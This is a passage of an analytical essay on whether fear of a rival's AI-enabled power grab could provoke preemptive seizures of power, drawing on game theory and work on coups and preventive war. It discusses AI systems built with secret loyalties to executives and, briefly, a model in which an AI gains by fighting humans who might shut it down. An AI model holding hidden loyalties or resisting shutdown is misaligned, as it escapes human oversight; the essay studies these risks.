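# Could fear of a rival's AI-enabled power grab cause others to seize power first?

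## What the worry is and the ideas needed to judge it

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a country, or over the world, that depends on advanced AI. Fear of such a seizure might help cause one. In April 2025, *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, published for general readers by the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warned that the risk could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", since even people with good intentions might be tempted to take power before "bad actors" did. It added, more hopefully, that almost everyone has an interest in making sure nobody can misuse the technology, because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to do so.

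In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours also worries that warnings from people who campaign against the danger could "trigger a scramble for power" if everyone came to think that everyone else was trying to consolidate power. It therefore suggests less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs".

### Who might seize power, and how AI would help

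The newsletter was summarising *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit. The report names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the groups most likely to try to seize power. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries mostly about states. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest concern, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, other non-democratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. He writes that companies have the models and expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

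Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies three ways in which such systems would make coups easier:

- AI could be loyal to one leader. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and some of those people refuse unlawful orders. Machines that replaced them and obeyed a single person would remove that check.
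- AI could have secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions, built into a system, to serve one person or group. The report sees executives of AI projects as the greatest danger here. Once AI does most of the work of building AI, few humans would be placed to notice.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs, accelerating progress at the leading project and government centralisation could all shrink the number of projects, while automation and security rules shrink the number of people inside each one who can use its best models.

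These reasons to think a power grab is possible are also reasons for suspicion. An outsider can't easily rule out a secret loyalty. Leaders with exclusive access could also hide how capable their systems are, so an official who looks at a company and sees nothing alarming may not have learned much.

### A country or the world

A struggle for control of one country differs from a struggle between countries. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson described three ways to seize power within a country: someone can subvert the existing armed forces in a military coup, a group can build up its own armed forces, or an elected leader can remove the checks on the office. Political scientists call it a self-coup when a leader already in office seizes unlawful power in this last way. In episode *46* of the AXRP podcast (2025), Davidson calls Venezuela the clearest complete case and says the moment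 when such a coup happens is fuzzy. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to act just before a rival does.

Davidson also draws there on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when the soldiers all come to expect that it will. This is why plotters want control of radio stations, and why some coups have succeeded with the support of only a small part of the army. Singh's claim is about who will win once a coup is under way, while the newsletter's worry is about who will start one, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

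Between states, the fear is that one will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that a state with such a lead could forcibly shut down every other AI programme, which would make its dominance permanent. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), foreign governments may fear that the United States would use its lead to threaten their country's survival, which the paper calls "trampling". They may fear this even while experts remain deeply unsure whether such a lead is technically possible.

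The domestic and international struggles have different restraints. Someone trying to seize power at home faces courts, police, colleagues and voters, at least until AI replaces or overpowers them. States have no court above them that can enforce a verdict, but several have nuclear weapons. Each struggle can also lead to the other. Forethought notes that whoever staged a coup in the country leading in AI might go on to control the rest of the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists foreign enemies, as well as company insiders and sitting leaders, among those who might take over an automated military.

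### Preemption, prevention and milder responses

An actor preempts when it takes control because it believes a rival is about to do so. It acts preventively when it takes control because it expects a rival to become too strong later, whether or not that rival plans anything soon. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of preemption in war, and its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a standard example of prevention.

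A general who thinks the president's drones will surround parliament this week has a preemptive motive to seize power first. If the general only sees that the president will control the whole army once it is fully automated, the motive is preventive. Good information about the president's plans could calm the general in the first case but would help much less in the second, because even a president who means no harm today can't credibly promise how he will use total control in five years. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

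Preventive motives may matter more between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have historically started preventive wars when they feared a rival could gain a decisive advantage, but gives reasons to doubt they would do so over AI. Destroying a rival's programme might not be feasible, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. War would be more likely, according to the paper, if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

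Most frightened actors will probably respond without seizing power. They can race to build stronger systems, sabotage the rival's, regulate, or look for allies. Amodei, for example, fears a worldwide AI-enabled dictatorship, and he proposes denying China advanced chips, supplying AI to the defence agencies of democracies, restricting what those democracies may do with it at home, building an international taboo against the worst uses, and watching AI companies closely. Evidence that fear makes governments race is therefore weak evidence that it makes anyone stage a coup.

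The milder steps can still lead towards a power grab. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government fears that China will overtake it and merges all American AI development under a single secret council. Within a few years, the executives of the leading company are powerful enough to take over the council. Fear of a foreign rival has made a power grab at home possible, though nobody involved set out to preempt anything.

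### When a prophecy fulfils itself

The sociologist Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. In his example of a bank run, depositors who wrongly think a bank is insolvent all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds that the belief must have caused the outcome, so that a different belief would have led to a different one. If police attack an unruly crowd because they think it is violent, and the crowd fights back, their belief was self-fulfilling only if the crowd would otherwise have gone home peacefully. If the crowd would have turned violent anyway, the police were right. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved wrongly think the belief was true all along. Power grabs don't need that second condition, since two rivals could both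 understand that their fear of each other was creating the danger and still try to seize power first.

In a self-fulfilling cycle, the expectation of a seizure of power causes one that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the head of an AI company takes over a government and says that the president was about to abolish elections. We can test this claim by asking two questions.

- Would the executive have held back if he had trusted the president? If he would have gone ahead regardless, the cause was ambition and the fear was a pretext.
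- Would the president have left elections alone if nobody had been plotting against him? If he was going to abolish them anyway, a seizure was coming in any case, and the executive's fear only changed who carried it out.

The seizure is self-fulfilling only if the answer to both questions is yes. A president who was preparing to act, but only because he feared the executive, still meets this test. That case is the full cycle, in which each side's fear justifies the other's.

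In practice the second question may have no answer. In a bank run, depositors' belief that the bank will fail comes true. But an executive who seizes power first, believing that the president will otherwise do so, prevents the president from doing it. The executive's action confirms only the general expectation that somebody would seize power and any fear the president had of the executive. Nobody can then observe what the president would have done, and the new ruler has every reason to insist that the threat was real.

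People can also see self-fulfilling prophecies where there are none. Biggs reviews statistical work on American banks from before federal deposit insurance and finds clear evidence that runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors before the panic. Biggs thinks that people act on unproven beliefs most readily when a mistaken precaution does little harm and waiting could lose them everything. That fits a depositor better than someone plotting a coup, because withdrawing savings from a sound bank is a nuisance, whereas a failed coup tends to end in prison or death.

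In a fictional story from Forethought, Nathan Reeves runs a US government superintelligence project and fears that Pentagon officials will weaponise his technology. He has every new system made secretly loyal to him, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves takes over the country. He acts out of fear of what others would do with AI, but nobody else in the story was planning a coup, and he never thought they were. The story shows how fear can lead a well-meaning person to seize power without any self-fulfilling cycle.

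### Three situations from game theory and politics

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe, so both can become more afraid even if neither has bad intentions. For example, a government that fears invasion might buy autonomous weapons and put them under the head of state's direct command. This looks like preparation for a self-coup to the opposition, and perhaps to the generals. Similarly, if a company restricts access to its best model to keep spies out, officials have grounds to suspect that a few executives want it for themselves.

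What frightened rivals then do depends on what they want most, and game theory offers two simple models of this. The first is the assurance game, often told as a stag hunt. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters have lost sight of each other. Together they can catch a deer, which both prefer, but either can give up and catch a hare alone. A hunter who keeps waiting for the deer after the other has left goes home with nothing. Each therefore wants to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that a race to superintelligence between states has this form, because the race is so dangerous that both would be better off holding back. The game has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither side gains by changing course alone: both hold back, or both race.

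In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal for confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Two rivals who could each seize power face the same dilemma if the best outcome for each is to seize power while the other holds back, and the second best is for both to hold back. The stag hunt differs only in that these two outcomes switch places, so each rival would rather hold back if the other does too.

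| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Both hold back | Seize power alone | Both try | Only the rival tries |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Seize power alone | Both hold back | Both try | Only the rival tries |

This small difference determines whether fear matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side seizes power whatever it believes about the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. The seizure would happen even without fear, so it fails the test for a self-fulfilling cycle. In an assurance game, each side's choice depends on how likely it thinks a rival's seizure is. Seizing first has the higher expected payoff when that probability is above a certain level, called the preemption threshold.

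The rivals may also want different things. Suppose one side would gladly share power while the other wants sole control. The second will act whatever the first does, so the first should act too if it knows this. The newsletter's well-meaning actors believe they are in the first side's position. If they are wrong and the rival would have been content to share, their mistake produces a conflict that neither side wanted.

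Both models assume that seizing power removes the threat. A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety newsletter doubted this, arguing that unless the usurper could also cut off rivals' chips and electricity, the rivals could keep running their own AI systems and the coup would bring no lasting power. If that is right, striking first is worth much less than the table suggests.

Four views of the worry start from different assumptions about these payoffs:

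- Fear alone can cause a seizure of power, even among rivals who would all prefer that nobody seized it.
- Moving first pays whatever the rival intends, because the prize is so large that fear adds little to the temptation.
- A well-meaning actor should take control first, since somebody will and the others would be worse.
- Fear restrains rivals instead of provoking them, because it drives them to deter one another, accept limits and unite against anyone who tries.

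## The case that fear alone can cause a seizure of power

Suppose a president and the head of an AI company would each rather share power than rule alone. Either could seize control, neither can tell what the other is planning, and whoever waits while the other acts loses everything. According to the first of the four views, this may be enough to produce a coup, even if both are rational and neither is ambitious. Each only has to think the other might act, perhaps out of the same fear.

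The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) gave this idea its classic form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. With nuclear war in mind, he asked whether two rational players could be "victims of the logic that governs their expectations of each other". The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; later edition, Schelling 1980).

### Does fear compound by itself?

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either might fire in self-defence if he thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling pointed out that business partners who could each run off with the firm's money are in the same position, as are gangsters who suspect one another of talking to the police.

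Schelling built a model to test whether a small temptation to attack grows with every round of "he thinks I think". Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0, so both players prefer peace. Each player also has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, by accident or because it secretly prefers war.

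In this model, fear either leaves the danger of an attack unchanged or makes an attack certain; it doesn't gradually raise a 20% danger to 30%. If each player has a 20% chance of attacking when it shouldn't, and the other side has decided to wait, deciding to wait is worth 0.64 and deciding to attack is worth 0.4. Both therefore decide to wait, and the danger from each side stays at 20%. If the chance is 80% on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack for certain. The switch comes at 50%. If even one player is above that level, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well.

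The reason is that if the risk of an unprovoked attack is too small to make either player strike first, and both know this, neither needs to fear a preemptive strike, so their suspicion doesn't escalate. For example, a president who is mildly worried about a company shouldn't become more worried merely because the company is mildly worried about him.

Schelling's players are unusually calm and well informed, though, and he went on to describe how fear can build up gradually when people are less perfect:

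- People get nervous. If fright makes the householder more likely to pull the trigger, the burglar sees this, becomes more frightened himself, and so frightens the householder further.
- Groups decide by vote. In a council whose members have different breaking points, more of them vote to attack as the danger rises. If the result also depends on chance, such as who is absent that day, the probability of an attack rises smoothly with the fear of one.
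- Warning systems make mistakes. A side that fears an attack can decide to act on weaker evidence. It then misses fewer real attacks but is more likely to launch its own because of a false alarm, which gives the rival a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

The problem with warning systems could easily arise with AI. A government might decide to treat any unexplained use of a company's computing cluster as a sign of a plot. The company's executives would then have to react faster to signs of troop movements, because a false alarm could bring troops to the datacentre. Schelling found that such a process can stabilise or keep escalating, depending on the numbers. Even if it stabilises, both sides would be better off if both had less sensitive systems. This would be hard to arrange, because neither can observe how long the other will wait for confirmation before acting in an emergency.

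### The preemption threshold

The same reasoning applies to two rivals who must each choose whether to wait or seize power. Each gets one of four payoffs:

| | The rival waits | The rival seizes |
|---|---|---|
| I wait | W | L |
| I seize | F | B |

If p is the probability that the rival seizes, waiting is worth (1 − p)W + pL on average, and seizing is worth (1 − p)F + pB. Seizing is therefore better when p(B − L) is greater than (1 − p)(W − F). This happens when p is above

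p* = (W − F) / ((W − F) + (B − L)).

This is the preemption threshold. W − F is what an actor loses by seizing power from a rival who would have waited, and B − L is what it loses by waiting for a rival who seizes. Schelling gives an equivalent formula in a footnote and explains its two parts the same way.

Suppose W = 10, F = 8, B = 3 and L = 0. A rival loses 2 by mistakenly seizing power and 3 by mistakenly holding back, so the threshold is 2/5, or 40%. If ruling alone becomes more attractive and F rises to 9.5, a rival loses only 0.5 by mistakenly seizing power, and the threshold falls to 0.5/3.5, or about 14%. Both rivals still prefer sharing power to seizing it, but each will now seize it if it thinks there is more than about a 14% chance that the other is about to.

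As long as F is below W and B is above L, this is an assurance game with two stable outcomes. In the first example, a rival who is sure the other will wait expects 10 from waiting and 8 from seizing, while a rival who is sure the other will seize expects 3 from seizing and 0 from waiting. Only the expectations differ between the two cases. A rival who puts the chance of a seizure at 39%, just below the threshold, waits, and one who puts it at 41% seizes. If F rises above W, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which is the starting point of the view that moving first is always better.

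The formula also shows why a player can gain by limiting itself. If a company lets officials inspect its models for secret loyalties, a coup becomes harder for its executives and their F falls. The government then has less reason to fear them, and so to move against them first. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can't do business until both have one.

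### How a few dangerous rivals can frighten everyone

Schelling's players knew exactly how dangerous the other was. Baliga and Sjöström dropped this assumption in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) and found that fear can compound after all. In their game, two governments each decide whether to build new weapons. Building has a cost, c, which varies between governments, and each government knows only its own. A government that builds alone gains a small advantage, µ. A government that doesn't build while the other does loses a much larger amount, d. A few governments have costs below µ and will build whatever the other does, while the rest would prefer that nobody built.

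The few aggressive governments build arms, and governments that are almost aggressive do too, because they might be facing an aggressive one. Slightly more peaceful governments then have two groups to worry about, so they build as well, and this can continue until even the most peaceful government builds. An arms race can therefore be certain even if each government thinks its rival is extremely unlikely to be truly aggressive.

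The same thing can happen with power grabs. Suppose that a president and an executive each know their own preemption threshold. About the other, each knows only how common the different types of people are in such positions:

| Share of possible rivals | Their threshold | Chance of a seizure they face, from the rows above | Total share who seize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None: they always seize | – | 10% |
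| 15% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 100% |

People who will tolerate at most an 8% chance that their rival seizes power face a chance of at least 10%, so they decide to seize it themselves. That raises the chance to 25%, which is too high for people whose limit is 20%. Once they also decide to seize power, the chance is 50%, and even the calmest group decides to act. All of this reasoning happens before anyone acts and requires no news about the rival.

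In 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), neither person is the type who always seizes power, so both would have preferred mutual restraint, but they seize power anyway. These cases pass the test for a self-fulfilling cycle because each person would have waited if they had trusted the other.

If the second group's threshold is 12% instead of 8%, its members tolerate the 10% chance of a seizure, so the chain stops and only 10% of people seize power. In 81% of pairs, nobody does. Raising the threshold of 15% of people by four percentage points therefore increases the chance of peace from zero to 81%. Cutting the share who always seize power from 10% to 7% would also stop the chain, even with the threshold at 8%. With the 12% threshold, mutual seizure is still possible, because people would all seize power if they all expected others to, but it is no longer the only possible outcome.

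Baliga and Sjöström use a continuous range of types instead of four groups, so there is always a government only slightly calmer than the last one to act. Even a tiny share of aggressive types can therefore start the chain. Whether it reaches everyone depends on what they call the multiplier condition, which requires that, for every value of c, the share of governments with a cost of c or less is at least c/d. When µ is very small, c/d is roughly the preemption threshold of a government with cost c, so the condition means that at least 5% of possible rivals would act on a 5% risk, at least 30% on a 30% risk, and so on. It holds if costs are spread evenly and fails if low costs are rare enough.

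The argument depends on how many people close to power would act on a small suspicion, which is hard to measure. If such people are common, restraint can collapse even when hardly anyone wants to be a tyrant, though it can survive a few would-be tyrants if almost everyone else is hard to frighten.

Baliga and Sjöström also show that the chain can't start if everyone knows one side's preferences. Suppose it is common knowledge that the president's threshold is 45%. He sees only a 10% chance that the executive is someone who always seizes power, so he can wait. The executive knows this, so she can wait too, unless she is someone who always seizes power. So a government that is open about its preferences could calm its relations with a company even if the company stayed secretive.

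Talking can help as well, even though nobody can enforce a promise. One might expect every government to claim to be peaceful, in which case the claim would be worthless. Baliga and Sjöström find a subtler equilibrium. The most aggressive governments and the most peaceful ones both send a friendly message, and those in between send a hostile one. What happens next depends on the pair of messages:

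- After two hostile messages, neither side builds, because each has learned that the other is tough but not determined to build.
- After one hostile and one friendly message, both build.
- After two friendly messages, peaceful governments hold back and accept the risk that the other side is lying.

This works because the chain can get from the aggressive types to the peaceful ones only through the types in the middle. If people with thresholds of 8% and 20% identified themselves in the power-grab example, a friendly message could come only from the 10% who always seize power or the 50% with a threshold of 45%. A friendly rival would then have a one-in-six chance of being dangerous, which is below the calm group's 45% threshold.

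Some dangerous people can pass as peaceful by sending friendly messages. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British, which Hitler signed without intending to respect it. Their result also requires that dangerous people be rare, and talk doesn't help if most people would gain by striking a peaceful rival.

### When rivals see things slightly differently

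Rivals can distrust each other even without such doubts about character. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (working paper 2008, journal version 2010), Chassang and Padro i Miquel study two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. The value of peace varies over time, and each group estimates it with a slight error. Their estimates differ, so neither can be sure the other sees the situation the same way.

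With perfect shared information, peace can last as long as neither group gains by attacking a peaceful rival, which means that F must be no higher than W. The harm from suffering an attack doesn't matter, because nobody expects one in a peaceful equilibrium. But even a tiny difference between the readings changes this. If the two groups are equally strong, peace can then last only if W − F is greater than B − L, which means that the preemption threshold must be above 50%.

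The 50% can be derived by supposing that each group keeps the peace when its reading is above some cut-off and attacks when it is below. A group whose reading is exactly at the cut-off would think the other's reading about equally likely to be higher or lower, so it faces roughly even odds of being attacked. If its threshold is below 50%, it would rather attack than wait, so the cut-off was too low. The cut-off moves up until peace is valuable enough to bring the threshold to 50%. If peace is normally worth less than that, both groups attack in normal conditions.

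In the first numerical example, the threshold was 40%. Two perfectly informed rivals could keep the peace with those payoffs, but slight differences in their information would prevent it. F would have to fall from 8 to below 7 before restraint was safe. This is probably the strongest result in favour of the view, because even rivals who are almost perfectly informed can fail to keep the peace.

Some kinds of doubt are more dangerous than others. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, where one side's character is unrelated to the other's, a little uncertainty isn't enough for fear to cause conflict. If nearly all governments are known to have about the same moderate cost of arming, the multiplier condition fails and peace is possible. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, both sides are judging the same circumstances, and even the slightest difference in their judgments is enough. A president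 and an executive who know each other well might still disagree about whether the next AI system will make the current constitutional arrangement unworkable, and each might wonder what the other has concluded.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel separate two motives for attack. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, and the preemptive motive is the gain from attacking a rival who is attacking anyway. This leads them to some conclusions that would be wrong if rivals were perfectly informed:

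- Unequal strength can make peace easier. The stronger side has little to fear, and the weaker side gains little by striking first. The weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to make an attack on it unattractive.
- More weapons can make peace harder, if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. The authors suggest that nuclear weapons deter war but that semi-automatic guns can destabilise a country.
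- A promise of outside help can prevent an attack even if the help would arrive late, because it makes waiting less dangerous.

If unequal strength calms people, a close contest between two AI projects may produce more fear than a contest with a clear leader. But a clear leader would have a stronger predatory motive, so having one might not reduce the overall risk of a power grab.

If allies or loyal regional governments would eventually rescue the victims of a coup, and this raised L from 0 to 2 in the first numerical example, the threshold would rise from 40% to 67%, provided nothing else changed. But outsiders who end a conflict may also spare the attacker years of fighting, which raises F. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that the promise of intervention always helps if the victim's position would otherwise have kept getting worse relative to the attacker's. That would probably be the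 case if a usurper used AI to tighten control year after year.

### Is a race to superintelligence this kind of game?

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, treats the race between states as a trust dilemma, or assurance game. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman start from there and argue that the same beliefs make racing extremely dangerous, even for the winner.

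A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's datacentres before the project was finished. If nobody attacked, the leader would still have to control the system. An AI that suddenly overtook every army and every rival AI would have to have improved very quickly, leaving little time to work out how to control it. If the leader did control it, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their own country. An American project might therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. In the formula, these dangers keep F below W.

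Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 if both states hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't fit the argument in their text.) With these payoffs, the preemption threshold is 8/9, so a state would race only if it thought the chance that its rival was racing was above about 89%. Small differences in judgement would not start a race.

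The threshold is much lower in another example from the same paper. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China is 20% likely to build it if the United States doesn't. It considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it goes ahead. By that reasoning, it would go ahead whenever it thought China was more than 10% likely to build superintelligence. Both examples describe a trust dilemma, but restraint would be robust in the first and very fragile in this one. So showing that the race is a trust dilemma doesn't show that states are likely to cooperate.

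Katzke and Futerman think they are. They argue that mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race that states need only limited trust, and so verification could be far from perfect. The formula supports this only in part. In the two numerical examples earlier, mutual restraint is better than mutual seizure by the same amount, 7, but the threshold falls from 40% to 14% as F rises. A state is reassured by believing that winning would be much worse than not racing at all. A government confident of controlling its own superintelligence could be very easy to frighten, even if it agreed that a mutual race would be a disaster.

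In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the type of game two states face depends on the risk of catastrophe and the gap in their capabilities. In the "Trust" world, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing while the other races to a risky victory. In the "Preemption" world, the fear of being overtaken outweighs the fear of catastrophe, and a race is the only stable outcome. If this model is right, two governments could move from Trust to Preemption just by becoming more confident that they can control the technology.

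Katzke and Futerman write about states, but their argument may also apply to struggles within a country. Most executives and officials do well under the existing order and could lose everything by attempting a coup, so F is likely to be well below W. How much they fear waiting depends on what they expect to happen to them if a rival takes power. An official who expects to retire in comfort can wait much longer than one who expects to be shot.

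The same structure can apply to humans and an AI system. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a model in which humans either trust the system or shut it down, and the system either cooperates or fights. Peace can be stable only if the system would do worse by fighting, which is equivalent to F being below W. If there is a 1% chance at each step that humans shut the system down, and it values the future almost as much as the present, it gains by fighting unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' worth of reward in the conflict. Even when the system wouldn't gain by fighting, humans who suspect otherwise may shut it down first, so Saklakov concludes that its good intentions must be evident as well as real. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look more attractive than it may be. *Superintelligence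 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the same danger without the mathematics, as a security dilemma in which both sides might strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

### What has to be true for fear to be enough

The claim that fear "alone" causes seizures of power is a little too strong. In each of these models, something makes an attack possible before anyone becomes afraid: a few people who would seize power anyway, an accident, or circumstances in which peace is worth very little. Without such a possibility, two rational rivals who prefer to share power can wait. In the cascade example, 10% of people seize power out of ambition and the other 90% out of fear. With AI, the initial doubt arises easily because there may be secret loyalties and hidden systems.

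The rivals must also choose at about the same time, or at least without seeing what the other has chosen. If the executive could watch the president hand control of the automated army to parliament, she would have no reason to act. Many real power grabs are slow enough for opponents to see them coming. But a long rivalry can be more frightening than a short one, unless the rivals use the time to learn about each other. Schelling also let his players take turns, with a new chance of an irrational attack at each turn. If that chance is 5%, it adds up to more than 50% over fourteen turns, so whoever moves first attacks immediately.

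Waiting must also carry a real penalty. If the victims of a coup could usually reverse it, L would be close to B and people could be patient. Raising L from 0 to 2.5 in the first numerical example lifts the threshold to 80%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the penalty is worse in a race for human-level AI than in a nuclear standoff, because a nuclear power that is hit first can still retaliate, which makes waiting safer, whereas a state that loses the AI race cannot. But the paper assumes that the winner would dominate in every domain, which is one of the main points in dispute.

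If fighting back is worse than losing, fear makes people submit rather than seize power. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that a rival's aggression provokes aggression only if conflict would do little damage and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise it makes the other side back down. Suppose that two attempted coups at once would mean civil war, so that B is −2 while L is 0. Someone who was sure that a rival was about to seize power would then do better to submit. Fear is decisive only if the advantage of moving first is large enough that frightened people would seize power, but not so large that they would do so without being frightened.

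Finally, people have to follow the reasoning, or at least behave as if they did. If half of those with a threshold of 8% never worked out what the most dangerous 10% implied for them, the total in the cascade example would reach only 17.5%, which is too low to frighten the next group, and the chain would stop. On the other hand, nervous people may act long before any calculation would lead them to. The mathematics can't show which is more common, but experiments on first strikes offer some evidence.

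## The case that moving first pays whatever the rival intends

If two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance can't stop either of them from seizing power, because each does better by seizing it whatever the other intends. Proof that one rival was harmless would only show the other that it could take power without competition.

People who hold the second view think that advanced AI puts rivals in this position, or in one with much the same result. The power to be gained may be so great that rivals try to seize it. A commitment problem can also lead rivals to attack, even when neither wants to rule alone and neither has misunderstood anything.

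### How rivals who know everything can still fight

War destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree at the start on whatever division they expect the war to produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main explanations for why they don't. States have secrets and reasons to bluff, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, even if they understand each other's motives perfectly.

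Slantchev's lecture *Causes of War* (2005) illustrates the problem of trust with a numerical example. Countries A and B dispute a territory worth $10 billion now and another $10 billion in ten years. A has a 75% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 25% chance in ten years, because B's economy is growing faster. A war costs each side $1 billion, and the winner keeps the territory for good. Both sides know all of this.

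- In ten years, B could expect $6.5 billion from a war (75% of 10, minus 1), so it will insist on at least that much. A can hope to keep $3.5 billion.
- Even if B lets A have the whole territory until then, peace is worth only $13.5 billion to A.
- Attacking today is worth $14 billion to A (75% of 20, minus 1).

A therefore attacks, and B expects only $4 billion from the war. Both would gain if B could commit to leaving A $4.5 billion in ten years, since A would then get $14.5 billion in total and B $5.5 billion. B would make this promise today, but it would have no reason to keep it once it was strong. A attacks even though it isn't afraid that B will, because a declining state, as Fearon puts it, "fears the peace it will have to accept".

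Generals whose army is about to be fully automated are in A's position. The president might sincerely offer them rank, money and a say in policy for life, but once machines do the fighting, nothing would force him or his successor to honour the offer.

If the generals stage a coup for this reason, fear of a rival's AI-enabled power has caused it, but not through a self-fulfilling cycle. The president was going to gain control of the army whether or not anyone worried about it, so the generals' fear was accurate and didn't cause what they feared.

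States can face the same problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in preventive wars, preemptive attacks and other scholars' models of coups and civil wars. Rivals fight if the amount one of them could secure by force is about to grow by more than peace would save. In Slantchev's example, the amount B could secure by force grows by $2.5 billion, from $4 billion to $6.5 billion. Peace would save only the $2 billion that war costs the two sides together, so no deal is possible. A deal would be possible if war cost each side more than $1.25 billion, or if A's chance of winning stayed above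 30%.

AI could therefore cause trouble both by shifting power quickly and by reducing the losses involved in seizing it. If AI systems could carry out a coup in an afternoon, without bloodshed, the rivals would have less to gain from making a deal instead.

### First strikes, concessions and the cost of staying safe

Fearon illustrates the problem of preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without a sheriff they may be unable to escape it. In many prisoner's dilemmas, players who meet repeatedly can cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't punish the one who shot him.

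Powell explains this as another shift in power, because a gunslinger who decides not to shoot gives the other the chance to shoot first. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time. By Powell's formula, no division of the gains can keep the peace between patient rivals if fighting destroys less than about 29% of what they are fighting over.

Fearon doubted that states often face such an extreme case. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they didn't reason that one side would always want to attack. They had, after all, been living in peace with the same weapons. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage leaves fewer workable deals, which makes bluffs and quarrels more dangerous.

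Fearon was even more sceptical that two states which both prefer peace might fight out of mutual fear. He thought they could easily solve this problem by talking. His dismissal now seems too quick, because Baliga and Sjöström, and Chassang and Padro i Miquel, later showed how doubts about a rival's character, or tiny differences in information, can lead to conflict between rivals who would both prefer restraint.

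Compromise can also be dangerous if it changes who is stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Powell finds that rivals can usually make a series of small concessions without fighting, but that a single concession can lead to war if it greatly improves one side's chance of winning. This could be a problem for AI companies, because land can be handed over a strip at a time, while a company that hands over a copy of its best model gives up the whole model at once.

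Powell also describes how a state might fight even when power isn't shifting, because deterring a rival forever could cost more than removing it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Similarly, if a government could stay safe from a coup only by watching every large AI project forever, it might decide that taking them all over would cost less.

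### When an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

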